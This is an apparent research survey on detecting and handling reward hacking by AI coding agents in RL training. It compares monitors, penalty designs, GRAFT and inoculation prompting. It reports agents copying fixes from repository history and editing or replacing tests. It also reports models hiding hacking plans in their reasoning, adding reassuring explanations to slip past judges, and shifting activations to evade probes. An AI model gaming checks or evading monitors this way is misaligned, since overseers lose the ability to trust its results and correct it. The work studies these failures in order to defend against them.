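A monitor is a set of rules or a language model that reads traces and flags suspected hacks. A rule could flag any run that downloads a newer release of the date library. Rules take almost no compute and always give the same result on the same trace, but somebody has to anticipate the hack, and a rule can't determine why the agent did something. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, an agent working on the web framework Django was told not to modify the tests, so it wrote a separate file in the test directory to reproduce the bug. The team lists this as test tampering but acknowledges that the agent may only have wanted to reproduce the problem. A rule against new files in that directory would catch some tampering but also flag a normal debugging technique.

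A language model can take the context into account. Kezendirane compared rules and models on a task in which an agent matched orders to delivery records. The agent could see its score, the share of orders in its chosen scope that it had marked complete. It could raise this score by removing difficult orders from the scope or by marking orders complete without doing the work. It could also get an undeserved score through honest mistakes, such as entering the wrong quantity.

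To tell these cases apart, Kezendirane undid each suspected manipulation in the final state and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had worked. The table shows how the monitors did on 60 runs by a small Llama model, which included 14 hacking attempts and 35 honest failures. The monitors received the full trace and a list of the changes each action made.

| Monitor | Hacking attempts flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
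|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions to look for | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told which two actions to look for | 6 | 1 |

The rules use the same definitions as the labels, so they were almost certain to catch every attempt. The result still supports writing rules for known hacks, because models given a description of the same two actions did worse than the rules. Changing the Llama monitor's instructions mostly traded missed hacks for false alarms. Combining Gemini's verdicts with the rules caught all 14 attempts, with one false alarm.

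Giving the monitors more evidence didn't always help. Without the list of changes, the Llama monitor that looked for the two actions flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20, and the Gemini monitor that judged by effect caught 11 hacks instead of 9 but raised two more false alarms.

Kezendirane then tried a hack that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, in which the agent adds unrelated easy orders to the scope and completes them. In 16 of its first 20 judgements, Gemini described the extra orders accurately, but it never flagged them, even when told to judge by effect. It also missed all 25 cases in a repeat of the experiment. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 when it read the full trace, and none of 25 similar honest runs. But its explanations described actions that the agent hadn't taken, so the flags are poor evidence that it recognised the hack.

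These small experiments used one simple environment and modest models as monitors, but *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a similar failure in a much stronger model. When shown an agent retrieving the known fix from the repository's history, Claude Opus 4.6 called this "a routine investigation step", and it recognised the problem only after being given a report describing the exploit. A capable monitor can therefore understand what an agent did and still miss why it matters for the score. Telling the monitor how the grader works and which information is off limits should help, though a developer can't list every loophole in advance.

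Long traces are also difficult to monitor. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger (2026) in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

A developer who tests a monitor should check its reasons as well as its verdicts. HackBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, numbers every command in a trace, has the monitor identify the ones that constitute the hack, and compares the answer with audited labels. A monitor that flags the right run because of an action the agent never took would do badly on this test.

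Developers can use rules and models together. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model built to work at the command line, IQuest Research checks some actions before they happen. If a command would retrieve an existing solution, the system blocks it and tells the agent, which can then continue without cheating. After the run, the system audits the commands, outputs and submitted solution using fixed rules and a language model with written criteria. The developers exclude confirmed hacks from training and use them to improve the blocking rules. This approach can stop a known hack before it earns a reward, but the paper doesn't report how many hacks the audits catch or miss.

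### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before acting, and developers can keep this text as part of the trace. It can reveal the purpose of an action that would otherwise look normal. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, gives an early example in which a frontier model was supposed to repair a code repository and its reasoning showed that it was reward hacking. In the carbon date library from the first section, the agent's code distinguishes between default and custom settings, which could be a sensible design choice. The agent's reasoning shows that it made the distinction because the visible tests used the default settings.

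Bercovich and colleagues measured how much worse a monitor is at detecting hacks without this text. GPT-5.4 scored three versions of each of their 3,632 hacked traces for suspicion, along with 2,352 honest traces. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows the share of hacks the monitor catches when it falsely flags 5% of honest runs.

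| Version of the hacked trace | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove explicit mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| All of the agent's commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls only slightly, but the share of hacks caught almost halves. Because the AUC can stay high while the catch rate drops sharply, a developer should look at the catch rate at an acceptable number of false alarms. The effect also depends on the agent. Without commentary, the AUC was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.95 for those by GPT-5.4.

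These figures probably overstate how well a monitor would do during training. The agents that hacked had been told to, so they had little reason to hide their plans. The honest traces came from agents without that instruction, so a monitor could score well partly by noticing which agents had been told to cheat. The dataset also contains 1,216 honest solutions by agents that had been told to hack, which would make a harder comparison.

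METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) found that giving monitors access to the agent's reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking but was essential for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR explains that a hack usually appears in the agent's code or other output, while sandbagging may not. The best monitors caught 80–90% of bad behaviour with false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, though METR warns that many of its prompted examples were obvious.

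The two results are compatible if reasoning matters mainly for subtle hacks. In the data from Bercovich and colleagues, rewriting the reasoning reduced detection most for two kinds of hack that resemble normal work: using a method too simple for the task, and following the wording of the task but not its intent. If the date-parsing agent overwrites the expected dates, the edit is enough to identify the hack. But if the agent puts the day first whenever the input includes a time, its reasoning might be the only sign that it knew the tests always had the day-first setting on.

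An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a post introducing their tool, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan say that model monitors often failed to flag a hack when the agent gave a sophisticated justification for it. As a precaution, the monitor could score each trace twice, with and without the agent's commentary. If the run looks suspicious only without the commentary, a person should review it, because the agent may have had a good reason for its actions or its commentary may have misled the monitor.

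The absence of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that an agent is honest. Its written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer, and punishing suspicious thoughts in training may teach the agent to stop writing them down while it continues to hack. A developer who wants to rely on the written reasoning to detect hacking therefore has a reason not to base the reward on it.

### Comparing many traces

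A monitor that reads one trace has to know what counts as suspicious. The tool that Zhong and colleagues built, also named Hodoscope, instead looks for behaviour that is much more common in one group of runs than in others. It doesn't decide whether that behaviour is a hack. It works in five steps:

1. Split each trace into single actions, such as one command and its output.
2. Have a language model summarise what the agent did and why, leaving out details specific to the project. Reading a file then looks much the same in a date library as in a web framework.
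3. Convert the summaries into numbers and place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. Calculate where each group's actions are unusually dense.
5. Have a person open a few actions from those areas and judge them.

For a group g and a point p on the map, the fourth step calculates

difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p.

The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different sets of tasks. Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a repository and has the agent rewrite it. On this benchmark, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a distinctive cluster of searches through the repository's history, where the agent was finding the deleted code and copying it back.

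After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which also suggests that it had been avoiding most of the work. Zhong and colleagues report drops of about 12.5 percentage points for four other models. All the scores are consistent with a set of 16 tasks (own arithmetic). If so, these four models each solved two fewer tasks, and some of that difference could be chance.

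Zhong and colleagues also measured the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear hack. The third column shows a version that favours dense areas on one group's map without comparing that map with the others.

| Set of runs | Hodoscope | No comparison between groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
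| IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The saving is large when hacks are rare, as on ImpossibleBench, where they made up 1.1% of actions. On Commit0, a reviewer reading at random would have found the hack almost as quickly. Comparing groups made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the figure of 62 varied widely between repetitions. The counts also apply only to a reviewer who recognises a hack on sight, because a program checked the actions against a known definition. In the case studies, the researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes after reading at most 12 actions, but they were experts on reward hacking.

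The method is less useful when a hack is equally common in every group, and a hack that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. An unusual cluster can also be a legitimate strategy. During training, it would be natural to compare the current agent with an earlier version on the same tasks. If the date-parsing agent started downloading newer releases of the library, those actions should stand out on the map, but by then training might already have reinforced the hack many times.

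Once a reviewer has identified a hack, the developer can describe it to a model monitor, but this can make the monitor less accurate. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a monitor's instructions, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini. The share of hacks GPT-5.4-mini caught at a 5% false-alarm rate also dropped from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those hacks. Developers should test a monitor again after adding examples, as they would test a repaired grader.

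A model can also compare traces. Kezendirane cites TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues' (2026) benchmark of coding hacks, on which the best model scored 63% when it could compare traces and 45% when it couldn't.

### The Qwen Team's monitor

*The Verification Horizon* began with an automated review of how often its agent used suspicious methods on the training tasks. The agent worked in the sealed environments described earlier, where 59.99% of all runs passed. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the share of all passing runs that involved each behaviour.

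| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5% |
| Looks for an external fix or clues to it | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7% |
| Searches the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | 20% |
| Bases its patch on how the grader probably works | 8.78% | 56.39% | 8% |
| Fits code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 26% |
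| Changes tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 3% |
| Changes the test program or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% | 6% |

The team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and some of the runs are probably harmless, like the Django example. A run can appear in more than one row. Tasks with a fix that is easy to find may also be easier to solve, so the high pass rate for retrieved solutions doesn't prove that retrieval caused the passes. Retrieving solutions is still the behaviour the team had most reason to worry about.

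Behaviours that pass less often than average can also spread. Training reinforces a change to the test settings if it produces the only pass in a group of runs, even if such changes usually fail on other tasks. Code fitted to the visible tests passed less often than average but still appeared in about a quarter of the runs that earned the reward.

The team then trained with a monitor that worked as follows:

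1. **Log.** Record each run's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final change.
2. **Match.** Compare the log with a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, the kind of leak it suggests and the response. Examples are searching for the original code change on GitHub and opening a page that shows the accepted fix.
3. **Penalise.** When a run matches a high-risk pattern, reduce the reward through a penalty on individual tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates.
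4. **Sample.** After each training interval, collect traces from the current agent, giving priority to runs that passed or were flagged.
5. **Review.** Have a language-model agent read these traces and look for new shortcuts.
6. **Update.** Add recurring shortcuts to the list and use the new version in the next interval.

On the date task, the first list might cover downloads from GitHub. If the agent then learned to find the fix in a package registry, the monitor would miss it until the reviewer noticed the new pattern. Prioritizing passing runs makes sense because only a hack that earns reward gets reinforced. But a new hack can spread for the whole interval between reviews before anyone adds it to the list, and the reviewer may dismiss it as normal debugging, as Opus 4.6 did with the history search.

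The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A pass is "hacked" if the monitor flags it and "clean" if it doesn't. The rate of all passes is the sum of the two rates, calculated here from the team's figures. Each cell shows the result without the monitor, then with it.

| Benchmark | Hacked passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
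| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

On all three benchmarks, a developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor. During that agent's training, the ordinary pass rate could stay high while the clean pass rate fell sharply towards the end. Some of the 20-point difference in clean passes probably comes from this late decline, so the difference doesn't measure how much the monitored agent improved.

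### Testing the claim of clean passes

The larger problem is that the same monitor supplied the penalty in training and the labels in the results. Training pushed the agent away from whatever the monitor flagged, so a fall in flags was to be expected. It could have happened in at least three ways:

- The agent learned to solve more tasks honestly.
- The agent switched to hacks that weren't on the list.
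- The agent stopped doing harmless things that the monitor had been flagging by mistake.

All the team's example patterns concern looking up a solution. If the list has no pattern for code fitted to the visible tests, a run that produces such code counts as clean. The review step should reduce the problem, but the reported figures can't show how well it worked, because they don't count any hack that both the monitor and the reviewer missed.

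Clean passes also rose partly because fewer runs were flagged and excluded from the count. Without the monitor, 37.76% of runs were flagged, so at most 62.24% could be clean passes. Among the unflagged runs, 64.6% passed without the monitor and 61.3% with it (own arithmetic). The monitored agent may still have been better, because the unmonitored agent may have hacked mostly on hard tasks, leaving easier ones among its unflagged runs. The published totals don't show whether this happened, but comparing the two agents task by task would help.

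Some real improvement still seems likely, though its size is much less certain. Even if every clean pass by the unmonitored agent was honest, cancelling out the monitored agent's gain would require about a third of its clean passes to be hacks that both the monitor and the reviewer missed (own arithmetic).

An independent check should use evidence that had no influence on the training:

- **Seal the benchmarks.** Run both agents with the later history removed and the network restricted, as Jain did at Cursor. If the monitored agent really solves the tasks itself, its score should hardly change. This would detect look-ups that the monitor missed, but not code fitted to tests.
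- **Read unflagged passes.** Give people a random sample from both agents without saying which agent produced each trace. If none of 300 passes is a hack, the true share is probably below about 1%, provided that the readers would recognise one (own arithmetic).
- **Use other instruments.** Give both agents held-out tests and tasks with planted shortcuts, none of which played any part in the training.
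- **Test the monitor on known hacks.** Traces with audited labels, such as those in HackBench, show how many hacks it misses and how many honest runs it flags.

The last test needs to include traces from the trained agent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works during training, because the agent can learn to avoid detection.

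## What training does with a run flagged as a hack

A flag has no effect until the developer decides how to handle the flagged run in training. Monitors make mistakes, so this decision also determines what happens to honest runs that are wrongly flagged. The table compares five options for the date-parsing task, where a wrong flag means that the run contained an honest fix.

| Treatment of the run | What the agent learns from a real hack | Cost of a wrong flag |
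|---|---|---|
| Set the reward to zero | Hacking is no better than failing | An honest fix counts as a failure |
| Give a negative reward | Hacking is worse than failing | An honest fix counts as worse than a failure |
| Drop the run | Nothing | The agent learns nothing from an honest fix |
| Repair the task and run it again | The old hack no longer passes | Wasted work, and perhaps a repair that blocks honest fixes |
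| Confine the update to parameters that the developer later removes | To hack, but only through those parameters | Removal also deletes what the agent learned from an honest fix |

Only repairing the task removes the cause of the hack. This takes longer than the other options, so developers usually give the flagged run zero reward or drop it in the meantime.

The GRPO formula from the first section shows how the other treatments differ. Suppose eight runs attempt the date task, of which five fail without hacking, two fix the bug and one hacks. The advantages for this group were calculated for this report.

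| Treatment of the hack | Advantage of each honest fix | Advantage of each honest failure | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices it | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| Reward of −9 | +0.60 | +0.28 | −2.62 |
| Dropped | +1.58 | −0.63 | none |

A reward of −9 discourages the hack most strongly, but it also lowers the group's average below the honest failures' score, so training encourages those failures too. The honest fixes get about a third of the credit they would get if the hack scored zero.

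The treatments differ more when the flagged run is the only one that passed. Zeroing its reward or dropping the run makes all the remaining rewards equal, so the group provides no training signal. Any negative reward gives the flagged run an advantage of −2.65 and each failure +0.38. If the flag was wrong, training pushes the agent away from the group's only correct solution.

### When a penalty deters hacking

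Let an honest pass earn 1 and an honest failure 0, and let h be the probability that an honest attempt passes. Assume that a hack always passes the grader. The monitor catches it with probability d, and it then earns −P. Otherwise it earns 1. The average reward for hacking is

(1 − d) − dP = 1 − d(1 + P).

The average reward for honest work is h, so hacking stops paying when

d ≥ (1 − h) ÷ (1 + P).

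Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 20% of the time, a pass or an uncaught hack earns a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. For hacking to earn no more on average than honest attempts, the monitor must catch at least 80% of hacks if a caught hack earns 0, 40% if it earns −1, and 8% if it earns −9.

These figures seem to favour rare checks with severe penalties, but they leave out wrong flags. Suppose that the monitor checks only runs that pass and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. The average honest reward falls to h − hf(1 + P), and the condition becomes

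d ≥ (1 − h) ÷ (1 + P) + hf.

If the monitor also checks failed runs and flags the same share of them, honest work earns only h(1 − f) − fP. The table shows both cases for h = 0.2 and f = 5%.

| | P = 0 | P = 1 | P = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of hacks the monitor must catch** | | | |
| No wrong flags | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong flags on 5% of honest passes | 81% | 41% | 9% |
| Wrong flags on 5% of all honest runs | 81% | 43% | 13% |
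| **Average reward for honest work** | | | |
| No wrong flags | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong flags on 5% of honest passes | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Wrong flags on 5% of all honest runs | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.26 |

Wrong flags hardly change how many hacks the monitor must catch, but with a large penalty they can make honest work not worth doing. In the bottom right cell, an agent would get more reward on average by submitting something useless that the monitor never flags. Severe penalties are therefore suitable only for flags that somebody has confirmed, and people can review only a small share of runs.

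The monitor must catch a larger share of hacks on hard tasks, because honest attempts at them rarely succeed. With a penalty of P = 1, it must catch 10% of hacks on a task that honest attempts pass 80% of the time, but 49% on a task that they pass 2% of the time. If caught hacks earn zero instead, the figures are 20% and 98%. The 2% task is still within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered useful for training.

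The inequality also applies only if a larger penalty has a proportionally larger effect, which isn't true in standard GRPO. Suppose a group contains one hack and seven honest failures. The hack's advantage is +2.65 if the monitor misses it and −2.65 if the monitor catches it, whether P is 1 or 9, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. The monitor must then catch more than half of such hacks to discourage them on average, whereas the threshold from the inequality is only 10% when h = 0 and P = 9 (own arithmetic). Variants that skip the division keep the full effect of the penalty.

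A developer can also vary the penalty. *IR³* (2026), which concerns models trained on human preferences, describes a method that increases the penalty's weight when estimated hacking exceeds a ceiling and reduces it when hacking is back under control. Undetected hacks don't enter the estimate, so they can't raise the penalty.

### A comparison on a small model

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared several treatments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They published a first version of the work in December 2025 as a post, *Steering RL Training*. The model worked on medium and hard programming problems, earning a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The environment had one loophole that let submitted code replace the function that ran the tests.

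Nobody told the model about the loophole, and before training the model tried to use it in only 0.09% of attempts. Without any intervention, the model discovered the loophole in every training run within about 80–100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked 79% of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

The team then penalised or dropped flagged runs, using monitors of different quality and repeating each training run three times. With a monitor that was always right, both treatments worked. The hack rate ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with dropping, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The slight rise under dropping probably came from correct solutions that also replaced the test function. The monitor didn't count these as hacks, so training kept reinforcing that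 behaviour.

With imperfect monitors, penalising flagged runs stopped hacking more reliably than dropping them. Hacking rose above 20% in four training runs that dropped flagged runs, but in only one that penalised them. However, dropping flagged runs did less damage to learning. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

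Dropping flagged attempts can also fail suddenly. In one training run, the monitor removed more than half of the attempts. Correct answers were rare, so the few hacks it missed dominated the remaining updates.

The one failure with a penalty shows how the inequality works in practice. The penalty was 3.0, so a caught hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure (P = 0). The monitor caught 90% of hacks, which gave hacking an average reward of

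0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

In the team's later paper, honest work under such a monitor earns an average reward of about 1.25, so hacking seems to earn less overall. But GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and an honest attempt at a problem the model can't solve earns only 0.5. With P = 0, a monitor that catches 90% of hacks deters them only on problems where honest attempts pass at least 10% of the time. A penalty of 4.0 would have cut the average reward for hacking to −0.10, but according to the post, it would also hurt wrongly flagged runs more.

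A workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a second environment and called such interventions a viable path. But in the full paper by Wong and colleagues, which used ten repetitions and twice as many training steps, most training runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a language-model judge or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

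One likely reason for the difference is that the post's probe was trained on hacks from the same kind of environment, while the paper's standard probe was trained on other data on deception. In tests before training, the new probe caught 51% of hacks and the judge 67%. Both are below the 80% that the inequality requires when P = 0 and the model's initial solve rate is about 20% (own arithmetic). A probe trained on hacks from the environment itself again suppressed hacking well, but a developer can build one only after seeing the hack.

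The size of the penalty mattered in the way that the inequality suggests:

- At half the reward for a correct answer, a caught hack still earns more than an honest failure (P = −0.5). No monitor can then deter hacking on a task with h = 0.2, because it would have to catch 160% of hacks (own arithmetic). In the experiments, such light penalties didn't reduce hacking at all.
- At twice the reward (P = 1), hacking fell. But when the penalty also grew with the probe's score, 40% of training runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

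Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all ten training runs hacked on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later.

The paper's second environment rewards medical advice and gives partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved design with a probe lowered the monitor's threshold, used easier questions and dropped flagged answers. It reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but also reduced performance by 1.2 points. At that threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers in a test set. Developers can apparently tolerate many more wrong flags if they drop flagged runs than if they penalise those runs.

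The third environment rewards biographies for detail as well as accuracy, and the model hacked it by inventing facts. An improved judge suppressed this completely, but the best design with a probe reduced it by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. They tested only one small model, which didn't write out its reasoning, on tasks that took a single response.

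### Penalties can hide hacking

Penalising a run for what the agent writes in its reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning instead, according to Wong and colleagues' summary of a result OpenAI researchers reported in 2025. An agent that plans to copy the date parser's fix can avoid the penalty and keep the reward by no longer mentioning the plan.

The detection rate d in the inequality can change during training. When h = 0.2 and P = 1, a monitor that catches 90% of hacks at the start easily deters them. If training then teaches the agent to hide its hacks, and the monitor catches fewer than 40%, hacking becomes worthwhile again.

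Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that keeping the reasoning out of the reward, and judging only what the agent does, may not protect the reasoning either. Wong and colleagues' own experiments show that a model can also learn to evade monitors that read only its output. Hacks accompanied by reassuring explanations were slightly more likely to get past the judge, and they were more common in training runs that used the judge than in runs without a monitor. For example, an explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks in the monitored runs, compared with 5% in the others. Over three training runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that had not influenced the training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. A new judge brought in after training may therefore miss some of the same hacks.

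With a probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Dropping flagged runs prevented this shift but not the initial hacking, and it did not help with judges.

The pattern of a monitor's errors seems to matter more than their number. When Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made errors at random, those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, because the model had no pattern to exploit. More capable judges also lost less accuracy during training, though all had scored similarly beforehand. With the strongest judge, the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with the original judge.

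Penalties seem to work much better when the experimenters know which runs are hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested penalties and other treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model in an arithmetic environment. All of them reduced hacking below 20%, larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, and the model kept improving at the real task. These treatments relied on some access to the true outcome, which a developer with an imperfect monitor doesn't have.

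### Confining what the agent learns from a hack

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same arithmetic environment. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit the test that checked its answer. It could hack by making the test accept anything, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The paper's monitor recognised only the first of these hacks.

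When flagged runs received a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped using that hack and instead removed the rule in about 26% of runs, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacks.

Ward and colleagues' method, called GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the flag to decide which parameters to update:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to remove later.
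2. Let the agent attempt the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag a run, update both sets.
4. If it does, update only the removable set, with double strength.
5. Alongside this, train the set to be kept on its own, on tasks where the hack isn't possible.
6. After training, delete the removable set.

Hacks that the monitor recognises still earn the full reward, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them. If the monitor flagged a run in the date task for copying the maintainers' fix, training would strengthen copying only in the parameters that the developer later deletes.

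The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Before this training, the model had learned from example solutions to hack occasionally. The solve rates come from a version of the task without loopholes.

| Model | Solve rate | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| After GRAFT | 79.2% | 1.6% |

These figures imply a gain of 19 points, though the paper's text gives roughly 16. Deletion made a large difference, since the trained model used the recognised hack in up to 38% of runs with both sets of parameters still in place. The flags also mattered, because when Ward and colleagues updated both sets on every run, flagged or not, and then deleted one, the remaining model still hacked about 22% of the time.

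It's less clear why GRAFT also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't recognise. In this experiment, the agent never used them, perhaps because it already earned high reward from the recognised hack and didn't need another. That can't be the whole explanation, since in some simpler environments the agent used both kinds of hack throughout training. There, the removable parameters may have learned a general tendency to hack, leaving less for the other parameters to learn. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

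If every run in a group is a hack, GRAFT leaves the agent no honest work to learn from. Unflagged honest runs update both sets, so deletion may also remove some useful skill. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the real task. In one simple environment, swapping the hacks that the monitor could and couldn't recognise left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. The agent also continues to hack during training, so the sandbox has to contain whatever it tries.

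The evidence comes mostly from small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks and rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be better in practice.

GRAFT was tested on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, only by fine-tuning it on recorded runs from the dataset that Bercovich and colleagues published. Half of the runs contained hacks, and the monitor flagged a fifth of these. The GRAFT model never hacked when told to on 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on the honest runs hacked about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods had low hack rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method was trained only once.

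### Inoculation prompting

The treatments described so far all depend on flagging individual runs. Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions that the agent sees during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on flawed examples with prompts that explicitly asked for the flaw. When the example code worked only on the given tests, the training prompt asked for code like that. The developer removes the request when deploying the model.

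In the date task, the training instruction could say that any method of passing the tests is acceptable. The agent may then learn to hack only when it has permission. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly explains that the changed prompt ties the bad behaviour to a context outside normal use. In Wichers and colleagues' four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of ability. Prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training protected better against it, so developers can use this to choose among prompts.

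Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, as summarised by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic prevented this spread with inoculation prompting, but didn't examine whether the model still hacked without the prompt or how well it did on ordinary tasks.

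*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the finding about spread. Its inoculated models scored almost the same on measures of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Fine-tuning a model on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour changed its stated beliefs but didn't provide the same protection.

As a way of reducing hacking itself, inoculation has a mixed record:

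- On Qwen3-4B, some training runs ended with low hack rates, while others learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most.
- In *Countdown-Code*, it suppressed hacking quickly, but performance on the real task recovered only partly.
- In Ward and colleagues' experiments, it reduced hacking without eliminating it when every task had a loophole. When only half the tasks did, it performed as well as GRAFT.

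Inoculation can't wrongly punish an honest run, and the developer doesn't need a monitor during training. But the prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour well enough to elicit it. A prompt that names a specific loophole gives less general protection, while a broad one may fail to elicit a hack that the agent discovers only later in training. The reward still favours hacking, so the developer should measure the hack rate again with the prompt removed.

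## Human review and what it costs

A maintainer of the date library could read a flagged run and judge whether the agent had found the bug or copied the fix. But training produces far more runs than people can read, so the developer has to choose which ones to review.

### The price of a task, a run and a review

Writing a task usually costs $200–2,000, but Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned rare, complex software tasks that cost $20,000. The environment can cost more. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000.

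Running the agent adds to this. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute for one task as

500,000 tokens per run × $15 per million tokens × 64 runs = $480.

If a lab uses the task five times across its research and production training, the total is $2,400. The estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells training tasks and was arguing that labs should spend more on each one. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model, so it measures the income a lab gives up by not selling the compute, and the lab's own costs are probably lower. The run length was a forecast, and at the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues were seeing in August 2025, the same formula gives $480 over the task's life (own arithmetic).

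Some projects have also published prices and times for reading traces, but they were looking for ordinary errors, not hacks. For *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of 148 agent traces with labelled errors, annotators received $12.66 per trace for 30–40 minutes of work, or about $19–25 an hour. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took 84.3 hours to identify the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven experts checked 2,790 traces, two to a trace, after language models had suggested possible errors. Each expert spent over 300 hours, so a trace took at least 45 minutes of expert time on average (own arithmetic).

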